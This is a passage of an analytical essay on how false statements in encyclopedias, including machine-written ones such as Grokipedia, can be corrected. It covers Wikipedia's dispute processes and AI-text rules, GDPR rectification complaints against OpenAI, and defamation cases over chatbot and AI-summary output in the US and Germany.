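Every Wikipedia article has a public history where anyone can compare versions and see which account made each change, when, and with what explanation. The talk page shows the arguments, and the closing statement gives the reasons for the result. A reader who doubts a decision can check whether the closer took part in the discussion and whether the stated consensus matches what people wrote. Researchers can do the same on a large scale, as Im's team did with requests up to seven years old.

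The history shows how editors reached a decision, but it doesn't prove they were right. Most editors use pseudonyms, so a reader can see everything an account has done without learning who pays its owner. Disputes that involve personal information or allegations of harassment go to the Arbitration Committee or other trusted volunteers by email, and the public sees only the outcome.

Removing a libel also removes part of the record. After the deletions in October 2005, the public history of Seigenthaler's article began with the version of 24 September and showed no sign of the hoax. A reference work could avoid this by noting the date and reason for a deletion in the article's history without repeating the deleted words.

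### Minor articles and experienced editors

Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first months, defended its procedures on Techdirt in July 2026 while acknowledging their shortcomings. She considers the most popular articles on politics and philosophy thorough, but says "second-tier" ones do not consistently get much attention. She had recently corrected bias and disinformation in articles on AI regulation, LGBTQ rights in Nigeria and politicians in the Balkans, among others. She routinely fixes articles that play down negative information about their subjects.

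Wikipedia's living-persons policy made it easier to remove a bad claim, but someone still has to find it. The same weakness let the Seigenthaler hoax survive. False claims that flatter their subject may last longer than libelous ones, because the subject has no reason to complain.

Critics also object that the process is slow and favours insiders. Gustafson's advice on winning a dispute is to cite the best sources and the most relevant rules, stay calm and escalate one step at a time, which she concedes takes "a lot of skill and patience". A long-time editor has had more time to learn those rules than someone who has just found a false statement about themselves. In the study of requests for comment, participants' experience was a strong predictor of whether a request closed in time. Dario Taraborelli, then the Wikimedia Foundation's director of research, thought the results could help make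 such discussions more accessible to newcomers.

Wikipedia's rules partly address this objection. Immediate removal and the email team exist so that subjects don't have to master the noticeboards, and editors are supposed to treat subjects kindly, even those who break the rules. An ordinary reader who wants to correct the article on the dam gets no such help. If an experienced editor reverts the change, many newcomers will probably give up, and the history will show an undisputed article.

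### Larry Sanger's campaign and ban

Wikipedia's most insistent critic on political bias has been Sanger, its other founder, who left the project more than 20 years ago. He argues that it leans left, and he criticizes, among other things, the reliable sources noticeboard, where editors sometimes rate a publication as generally unreliable. This is a serious criticism of how disputes are settled, because if editors have ruled out many of the publications that take one side, that side may not have the sources to win an argument over a single sentence.

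In June 2026, Sanger proposed a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. While editors were discussing whether to accept it, he shared a link to the discussion with his 91,000 followers on X, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*. Canvassing means recruiting people likely to support one's own side. Wikipedia forbids it because anyone can join its discussions, so one side could easily fill them with supporters.

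Editors banned Sanger on 22 June. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) quotes the closing statement, which found a clear consensus that he had canvassed and was not on the site to help build an encyclopedia. Many participants also feared that he was encouraging people to expose the identities of anonymous editors. Some preferred to bar him only from certain topics or pages, but that option did not reach consensus.

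Sanger called the discussion a "kangaroo court" with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge. In his opinion piece *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show*, he wrote that a small clique had captured the site. According to DT Next's *Editing ban*, a Wikimedia Foundation press officer said Sanger was banned for canvassing, not for criticizing Wikipedia.

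Some editors also thought the penalty excessive. Randy Kryn argued in the comments on the Signpost's report that a reprimand and a short block would have been enough, and that other editors had punished Sanger for what he might do in future. Another commenter replied that Sanger had made credible threats to the safety of individual editors. An administrator told 404 Media that they had warned Sanger about similar behaviour two months earlier.

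Sanger's complaint about procedure has some merit. The people who accuse an editor can also join the discussion that decides the penalty, which no court would allow. The first ban also came before the discussion had been open for the required minimum of 72 hours. Anyone could see this mistake by comparing the timestamps, and editors corrected it by lifting the ban. A second administrator reinstated it about ten hours later, after the 72 hours had passed.

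The ban was a ruling on conduct, so it is not evidence for or against bias in Wikipedia. Gustafson's reply to the charge of bias is that the existing rules already allow an editor to balance an article by finding better sources. This is a good answer when an article omits something, but it is less convincing when the dispute is about which sources count, because the editors who would hear the complaint may be the ones who rated the sources.

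### Rules on machine-written text

Wikipedia's editors have become much stricter about language models since the summer of 2025. That August, they allowed administrators to delete obviously machine-generated, unchecked articles without the usual seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. On 24 November, they adopted a guideline against using models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025).

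On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors extended their guideline on writing articles with large language models to cover existing articles. It now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use one to translate articles and to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they check the result and the model adds no content of its own. More than 40 editors joined the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. The editor who proposed the guideline pointed out that an AI agent can work around the clock and cause far more disruption than a person.

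The German Wikipedia had voted 208 to 108 in February for a broader ban that also covers discussion pages (The Decoder, *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*). In June, Wales said that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). The English ban was still in force on 22 October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

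According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, editors may strike out or collapse comments that a model has obviously written, and repeated misuse can lead to a ban. A subject who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint therefore risks having it hidden, although getting help with grammar is acceptable. Quoting Grokipedia would not help, because machine-written works do not count as reliable sources unless a reputable publisher has checked them.

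An editor who adds or restores text known to come from a model bears the burden of proof, and other editors may remove the text without identifying a specific error. Wikipedia treats unsourced claims about living people in much the same way. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia with few volunteers and an unlimited supply of fluent text, since checking a paragraph takes far longer than generating one. The ban still lets editors use models as checkers, for example to look for contradictions within a long article, which some of Grokipedia's entries needed after the restart.

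### What a machine-written work could copy

Wikipedia's process depends on many people who disagree and who can each act without permission. If one editor is mistaken or away, another can step in. An operator cannot reproduce this just by adding talk pages, because the discussions would have no effect unless the participants could change the text. It could let trusted readers edit entries directly, but then a model would no longer write most of the text, at least where people disagree.

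An operator could easily copy most of the other parts without a crowd of volunteers. It could keep every version of an entry, with the reason for each change, and mark disputed sentences while a complaint is open. It could remove unsourced claims about living people as soon as someone objects and prevent the model from restoring them without a good source. It could also give subjects a private address to write to and have a person read the messages.

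It is harder to have someone uninvolved close a dispute when the same model writes the entries and judges the disputes. The operator would have to bring in people, or at least a different model. But a company could improve on Wikipedia by paying reviewers to take the long, tedious cases that volunteers avoid, which would let it promise every complainant a decision by a fixed date.

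## The legal right to have personal data corrected

People in the European Union can legally require an organisation to correct false information about them. This right, known as rectification, applies whether or not a reference work has its own correction channel. It comes from the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

The right covers only personal data, which the glossary of the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines as information about an identifiable living person. The Commission (DPC) is Ireland's regulator, and it supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. The right does not protect companies, events or ideas, so nobody could use the GDPR to correct the commissioning date in Grokipedia's entry on the Mejia power station. The family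 of the baseball player Bill Adair, who died in 2002, could not use it to correct an entry about him, but a living person whom the entry confused with him could.

The GDPR also applies to operators outside the EU if they offer a service to people there, but then it protects only people who are in the EU. An American subject, such as the Bill Adair who founded PolitiFact, could normally rely on it only if the operator handled the data in connection with an office in the EU.

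### A request, step by step

Suppose an entry falsely states that a doctor in Lyon lost her licence in 2019. Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the operator must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody has complained. Article 16 also lets the doctor demand the correction herself. If the entry is incomplete, she can have it completed, for instance with a statement of her own.

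The doctor can simply write to the operator, because the GDPR does not prescribe a form. During Grokipedia's freeze, when nobody was processing suggestions on the site, a letter to xAI from a subject in the EU would still have started a legal deadline. The request is free, and the operator may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing.

Article 12 gives the operator one month to report what it has done. The operator can take two more months if the request is complex or if it has many requests, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons within a month and tell the doctor that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. Ignoring her request is therefore a breach even if the entry turns out to be right.

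While the operator checks the claim, the doctor can ask it to restrict the data under Article 18. The operator may then store the sentence but generally not use it, which for an encyclopedia would mean hiding it from readers. Wikipedia's living-persons policy has a similar effect, but only for unsourced or poorly sourced claims. Article 18 applies whenever someone contests the accuracy of their data, so a politician could try to use it to hide a true but embarrassing sentence before an election. An operator could resist by citing the exceptions for other people's rights and important public interests, or the separate exemption for journalism.

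An extract from the medical register would probably settle the doctor's case. After correcting the entry, the operator must notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort (Article 19). It cannot write to anonymous readers, but it could notify companies that receive its entries through a data feed. If the doctor asks who received the data, the operator must tell her.

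If the operator refuses or ignores the request, the doctor can complain to a regulator under Article 77, normally the one in the country where she lives or works, which for her is France's CNIL. She can also sue the operator under Article 79, in France or in an EU country where it has an establishment, without giving up her complaint. A complaint costs nothing, and a regulator can order a correction and impose a fine. A lawsuit costs more, but she does not have to wait for a regulator to take up her case.

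### Who has to answer

The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a machine-written encyclopedia, this is normally the operator, because it decided to publish entries about people and have a model write them. An operator that rents its model from another company would still be responsible for what it publishes. A website that copies the entry becomes the controller of that copy, so the doctor may have to write to that website as well.

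In a group of companies, it can be hard to tell which one is the controller. noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed its *Complaint* (2025) over a false answer from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The complaint argues that OpenAI's American company controls the model and that the Irish subsidiary is mainly a sales office, with only 22 employees visible on LinkedIn. This matters because a company with a main establishment in the EU deals mostly with the regulator of the country where that establishment is. noyb wanted Norway's regulator to decide the case, but it went to Ireland.

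### The exemption for journalism

Article 85 of the GDPR requires each EU country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Countries must exempt journalism and academic, artistic and literary expression from parts of the regulation, including the right to rectification, as far as this is necessary. National laws set the details, so an entry might be exempt in one country but not in another.

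The operator of a machine-written encyclopedia could plausibly claim this exemption, because the purpose of an encyclopedia is to disclose information to the public. In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered a case about a Finnish company that published people's tax data. The court held that an activity can count as journalism if its object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, in any medium and even for profit.

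The CJEU suggested in its 2014 ruling on Google's search engine that the publisher of a web page may qualify for the exemption for journalism, but a search engine does not. A machine-written encyclopedia resembles both, since it publishes its own text but compiles it automatically from other people's pages. The exemption also applies only as far as freedom of expression requires. It could protect an accurate but unwelcome account of a politician's career, but freedom of expression seems unlikely to require keeping an invented criminal record online.

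British law adds the condition that the controller must reasonably believe publication is in the public interest. Such an operator could find this hard to meet, because a company can hardly claim to believe this about a particular entry that nobody there has read.

### Accuracy depends on purpose

Whether data are accurate depends on what they are for. The main ruling on this is the CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed a professional exam and asked to see his script. The court decided that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that he could not use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers afterwards. The script's purpose was to record what he knew on the day, so his wrong answers were part of an accurate record.

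The script would have been inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up the papers and attributed another candidate's answers to Nowak. Grokipedia's merged entry on the two Bill Adairs contains the same kind of error.

According to Helbing, in *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak*, exam answers do not become inaccurate just because the candidate later learns more. A newspaper article from 2019 is similar, because readers take it as an account of what its writers knew then. An encyclopedia entry, however, is meant to describe its subject as it is now. Grokipedia's statement in October 2026 that Keir Starmer was prime minister was therefore inaccurate, although it had been true when Grok wrote it.

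The same reasoning helps an operator that wants to keep a public edit log. A log line such as "The entry said until 3 May that the doctor had lost her licence" can be an accurate record of a false statement. But repeating the accusation could still harm her, so the log would be safer if it described the correction without quoting the old text.

An operator might also argue that its model is only meant to produce plausible text, so a false statement can be accurate for that purpose. OpenAI makes a related point when it warns users that ChatGPT's answers may be wrong. noyb replies that a company cannot avoid a legal duty with a disclaimer. Grokipedia's operator could hardly use the plausible-text argument for entries labelled "fact-checked by Grok".

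### Fabrications as personal data

A fabrication raises the more basic question of whether the GDPR applies at all. One could argue that the statement is not information about anyone, because the model had no record of the event and just put a real name into a likely sentence. If that were right, the people with the most outlandish false entries would have no right to rectification.

A right to correct inaccurate personal data makes sense only if false statements can be personal data. In Nowak's case, the CJEU said that personal data covers all kinds of information, including opinions, if the content, purpose or effect links it to a particular person. A false report that a doctor lost her licence is linked to her by its content, and it could lose her patients.

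The person must still be identifiable. An invented crime attributed to "John Smith", with no other details, may not identify anyone. The Swiss law firm VISCHER says in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that whether a person is identifiable depends on who writes the prompt and who has access to the output. An encyclopedia entry usually makes its subject identifiable by giving their profession, employer and home town.

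### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

Regulators disagree more about the model's weights. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, took the position that a language model stores no personal data. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) explains that a model breaks text into fragments called tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts numbers that represent how such fragments tend to follow one another. According to HmbBfDI, neither the fragments nor the numbers refer to a person the way an exam script or a vehicle identification number does.

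Researchers have extracted passages of training text from models, including personal details. HmbBfDI argues that this usually takes a deliberate attack by someone with expertise and access to the training data, which ordinary users lack. Under EU law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

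The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, concluded in December 2024 that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* says that a model's parameters may have "absorbed" personal data even though they store it only as mathematical relationships. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, whether through an attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant. Regulators have to assess each model individually. The EDPB adds that a model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training can never be anonymous.

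The EDPB's view is more convincing than HmbBfDI's, because models often give correct biographical details when asked an ordinary question about a well-known person. HmbBfDI is right that nobody can look up a person in the weights, but that only makes the data hard to find. Germany's federal regulator also says that models can reproduce personal information from their training data (BfDI, 2025). The EDPB did not explain how to correct a model, because the Irish regulator had asked it about anonymity and the legal basis for training.

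HmbBfDI and the EDPB differ less on the model's output. In one of HmbBfDI's examples, a person types their name into a company's chatbot and receives false information about themselves. HmbBfDI says this person can demand rectification of the output. The EDPB likewise says that people may be able to obtain "accurate or inaccurate" personal data from a model. So even under HmbBfDI's view, an operator could not refuse to correct an entry by arguing that its model contains no personal data.

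### Why a stored entry is an easier case

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) contrasts generated text with "an entry in a database or a text document", which a computer stores and retrieves. An encyclopedia entry is stored this way, so a regulator can read the same words that the subject complained about.

It can be hard to find out what there is to correct with a chatbot. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI in June 2023 for all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI replied in 2024 that its training data had no index by person, and that it could search for an identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about the individual. It searched for the complainant's address, found nothing and promised to filter their verified data from future training.

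The complainant had objected to an earlier reply, but didn't answer when the DPC asked whether the outcome was acceptable, so the DPC treated the case as settled. Its record is dated May 2025, nineteen months after the complaint. An encyclopedia has the index that OpenAI lacked, because its entries have titles. An operator may still need to search other entries for mentions of the person, but a computer can do that routinely.

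The remedies are also better, because an operator can hide a single sentence while checking it and then replace it without changing the rest of the entry. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the error may return when the model next regenerates the entry.

### The wrong birth date

noyb filed its first complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy with Austria's regulator on 29 April 2024. The complaint did not name the complainant, describing him as a public figure, but Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, told Fortune (2024) that it was him. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date for his birthday instead of admitting that it did not know.

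Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI answered that correction was impossible. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but this would have blocked everything else about him. OpenAI also described factual accuracy in language models as "an area of active research". noyb complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it held on Schrems or where the date came from.

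A wrong date in an encyclopedia takes one edit to fix. Blocking every answer about a public figure to remove such an error is drastic, and it would also keep accurate information from people with a good reason to ask for it.

noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, records that the Austrian regulator tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024. In June OpenAI sent Schrems a reply to his request for access, which noyb considered incomplete. The Austrian regulator decided in September that the case was not its alone, and by January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at the DPC. On 26 October 2026 the case list on noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still gave it as pending, two and a half years after noyb had filed it.

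### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway who has never been charged with a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Those details make it hard to argue that the story was not about him, and they could have made it more believable to a neighbour.

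Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb describes as a template answer. On 20 March 2025, noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian regulator. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model, to temporarily restrict the use of Holmen's data, and to fine the company. The complaint relies only on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), not on the right to rectification in Article 16. noyb may have chosen this for tactical reasons, because the principle applies without a request from the subject and noyb did not have to identify which stored data OpenAI should rewrite.

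OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that online search had since made answers more accurate (BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) says that ChatGPT no longer tells the story about Holmen, but that the false data may still be in the model and he has no way to check. The original conversation also remained stored.

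The disagreement over whether model weights contain personal data could determine how much Holmen wins. If they contain none, as HmbBfDI holds, OpenAI may have to do little more than delete the stored conversation and keep the story out of future answers. Under the EDPB's approach, the DPC could ask whether the model still contains false data about Holmen. It would then have to decide what counts as a "reasonable step" when OpenAI cannot find a sentence in the weights to delete.

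By 30 June 2025 the DPC had become the lead regulator in this case too. On 24 November 2026 noyb's website still listed the case as pending, with no new log entry for almost 17 months. Before noyb brought such cases, Gawronski (2023), in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, had complained to Poland's regulator on behalf of the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, about whom ChatGPT had invented biographical details.

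### Italy's annulled fine

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted much faster. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data, and noyb writes that inaccuracy was one of the regulator's concerns. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 and published its reasons in May.

According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante had no power to issue the fine. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main establishment leads cases that affect several countries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment in February 2024,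 nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that the breaches it was punishing had ended before this change, but the court held that every case without a final decision had to move to Ireland, whether the breach was over or not.

The breaches for which the Garante fined OpenAI included training without a legal basis, poor privacy information, missing age checks and a failure to report a data breach, but not inaccurate answers. The judgment therefore doesn't weaken the right to rectification, but it affects who can enforce it. *Establish, Then Escape* criticises the court for not showing how the DPC could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If the DPC has no such power, nobody may be able to punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT.

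As long as a foreign operator of a reference work has no recognised establishment in the EU, regulators in several countries can investigate it at the same time. On the court's reasoning, the operator could move all those regulators' unfinished cases to one country by setting up an establishment there.

### Years of waiting

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that no other European regulator had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026. Fines are uncommon in general. PPC Land cites EDPB figures showing that 1.3% of GDPR cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. That rate is a poor measure of how often entries are corrected, since a regulator can get an entry changed without fining anyone, and a complainant may want nothing more.

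Regulators have sometimes secured changes quickly. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI introduced age checks, a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on European users' public posts, and X agreed the following month to stop for good. But those cases affected millions of people. A regulator is less likely to seek an urgent order over one false sentence, so the doctor in Lyon may do better to sue.

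Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 45% more contacts from the public in 2025 than in 2024, and in early 2026 the number was 60% above the 2024 level, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026). The article attributes much of the increase to people using language models to write their complaints. Operators of machine-written reference works should expect to receive more complaints too.

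In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, mainly to clarify when companies may train AI models on personal data. Its draft would also have treated information as personal only for organisations that can reasonably identify the person. That could weaken a claim about a model's weights, but it would matter little for an entry titled with the subject's name.

The United Kingdom kept the right to rectification when it left the EU. The British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016) still requires controllers to notify recipients of a correction. But the UK has left the EU's one-stop-shop, so its regulator can decide a complaint about a foreign operator without passing it to the Irish regulator. Since June 2026, British law has also required organisations to give people a way to complain about the use of their data, such as an online form, and to acknowledge each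 complaint within 30 days.

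## Defamation claims over machine-written statements

People and companies can both sue for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A company cannot use the GDPR to dispute a false statement about itself in a reference work, because the GDPR protects only people. In the United States, which has no general right to rectification, defamation is often a person's main legal claim too. The leading cases concern chatbots and search summaries, but much of their reasoning also applies to encyclopedia entries, and some of it fits entries better than it fits chatbots or search summaries.

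### What a claimant must show

The details vary between American states, but a claimant generally has to prove a false statement of fact about them, publication, fault and harm. Suppose an entry claims that a roofing firm in Ohio settled a fraud case that never existed. This is a statement of fact because anyone can check it against court records, whereas calling the firm "mediocre" would be an opinion. Publication means that someone other than the claimant received the statement. Harm could be a lost contract, and some states presume harm when the accusation is as serious as a crime.

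Fault is the difficult part of these claims. A private person or firm usually has to show at least negligence, meaning that the publisher did not take reasonable care. Public officials and public figures have to show actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The Supreme Court set this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, so that critics of officials could make honest mistakes. The claimant must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence and, if the publisher is an organisation, must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind.

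A claimant who sues a newspaper can question the reporter and read the editor's emails. If a model wrote the sentence, perhaps nobody at the company read it before it appeared. The engineers know that their model sometimes invents things, but that is different from knowing that a particular sentence is false. Negligence is easier to apply, because a court can ask whether the operator should have built in a check, such as confirming that each cited page supports the claim attached to it.

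If someone at the company that publishes the entry reads a complaint and leaves the sentence up, the claimant can argue that the company now knows the sentence is false. A bare denial may not be enough, since people also deny true accusations. The roofing firm should therefore attach a letter from the court or the prosecutor to its complaint.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI that year, in what was apparently the first lawsuit over a chatbot's defamatory output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

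A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact (Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025)). ChatGPT had warned users about inaccuracies, and Riehl admitted he had not believed the summary (Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025)). Walters was also a public figure and could not show actual malice. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had not even been negligent, because it worked to reduce hallucinations and warned people about them.

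Walters had called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a story while admitting that it may be untrue (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025)). The objection is fair, since a newspaper could hardly escape liability for printing an invented crime by adding a line about possible errors. But the only known reader was a journalist already working on a story about the lawsuit, and he didn't believe the output. An encyclopedia has many readers who know nothing about the subject. An operator that labels its entries "fact-checked", as Grokipedia did, would also find it harder to argue that nobody should take them as fact.

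### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has readers who believed the false statement. In late 2024 customers began cancelling contracts. They said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River's executives tried Google's correction tools without success before deciding to sue, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025).

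Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 (PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*). According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited reported such a case. Wolf River may need to show only negligence if the court treats it as a private claimant, and the failed attempts at correction would help it do so. The lawsuit was still pending in November 2025.

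### Starbuck v. Google

In December 2023, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck found that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist, and he asked on X for a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck sent Google two letters in the summer of 2025, both of which reached its legal department, and sued that October. He based the lawsuit on 22 later statements, including invented accusations of rape and an invented guilty plea over a shooting.

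Google replied that Starbuck had misused its tools to produce these statements and had not named anyone they misled (Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Google did not argue that the statements were true. On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, which now moves to the exchange of evidence (Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

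The ruling is narrow, because at this stage a Delaware court assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether the claim could succeed. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. Adams distinguished the case from Walters's, which ended only after both sides had gathered evidence. She declined to consider Google's disclaimers because the court did not know which users had seen them.

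The letters are Starbuck's best evidence of fault. Adams thought it possible that they had listed the same false statements and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing. But the letters were not before the court. If Starbuck had complained in them about one invented crime, Google could argue that it did not know about the next one. A stored entry would give a claimant a stronger case, because the sentence in the complaint would be identical to the one still on the page. Publication would also be easier to prove. Adams notes that courts presume it for articles in periodicals, whereas Starbuck may struggle to identify who received each answer.

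Starbuck's complaint also relies on answers in which Google's AI allegedly said that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage its executives' political opponents. Adams called the claim of deliberate engineering "sensational" but would not rule it out before seeing any evidence, because the AI might be able to examine its own design.

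A chatbot's confession seems weak evidence of what Google knew. The same tools had allegedly invented crimes, an ex-wife and sources, and a chatbot can invent a confession just as easily, especially if the user asks leading questions. A precise number is no more reliable unless the model had access to usage records. Google's actual logs, training instructions and emails would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

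The requirement to show what particular people knew gives operators of machine-written works an incentive to keep people out of complaint review. If Grok alone reviews and rejects a complaint, xAI could argue that no person there ever learned of it. That argument might fail, because the Supreme Court has treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. Still, a subject with a serious complaint would be wise to write to the operator's legal department as well as use the suggestion form.

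### Whether Section 230 covers a model's text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Someone defamed by a Wikipedia article can therefore normally sue the editor who wrote it but not the Wikimedia Foundation. The protection does not cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

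The argument against protecting model output is that the AI company's own system composed it. If, as Wolf River alleges, no source contained the sentence about its settlement, then no other person provided that sentence. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, suggesting that AI that generates new content does more than select or digest other people's content.

Defenders of immunity reply that a model responds to a user's request by recombining text that other people wrote, much as a search engine does. In 2016 a federal appeals court protected Google over a search snippet that ran two neighbouring court cases together, so that a man's name appeared beside an unrelated charge of indecency with a child. An operator could compare that snippet to a model's output that merges two people with the same name.

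The comparison with Google's snippet fails when a model writes new sentences, because the snippet only shortened an existing page. An encyclopedia could therefore have protection for some sentences and not others. xAI would have a good argument for text it copied unchanged from Wikipedia, and perhaps for a reader's suggestion published word for word. It would have a poor argument for a biography that Grok composed. Faithful paraphrases of a false source are harder to classify. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's case.

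### German orders against xAI and Google

Under German law, a claimant who only wants a false statement to stop does not have to prove fault. In August 2025 Grok's account on X posted a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state money, including the campaign group Campact. Campact denied receiving any. In September the Hamburg Regional Court (2025) ordered xAI not to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. xAI had the burden of proving the damaging claim and offered no evidence.

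The Hamburg Regional Court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account, even though a machine had written them. The court reasoned that users would give the statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. The same reasoning would apply even more readily to an encyclopedia.

The Munich Regional Court I (2026) went into more detail in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. In January 2026 these summaries falsely linked two related publishing companies to subscription scams. The first source they cited was a law firm's article that did not mention either publisher. On 2 February the publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the publishers filled in its online form. Eight days later a search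 still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

In May the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, again with fines of up to €250,000. It held that the summaries were Google's own statements, because they evaluated the search results in new words and contained claims that did not appear in any of them. Google therefore could not use the exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act for companies that host other people's content. The fact that readers could check the links did not help Google either. The court also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made.

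The court did not decide whether Google had a duty to check a summary before anyone complained. But once the publishers had complained, Google had to compare the text with its sources, even if the error was not obvious. This rule suits a correction channel because the operator has the sources and the complainant may not know which ones the model used.

The publishers won only in part because they failed to disprove a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not consider that claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*). Google was planning to appeal in June (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

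Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of AI search summaries. It held that users understand them as drawn from other websites and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial statements (Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026)). That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it does not directly contradict the Munich judgment. Its reasoning also applies poorly to encyclopedias, because readers use them for the articles themselves, not to find other sites. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that a false AI summary could be unlawful, but it dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

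### Volokh's proposal for a duty to act on notice

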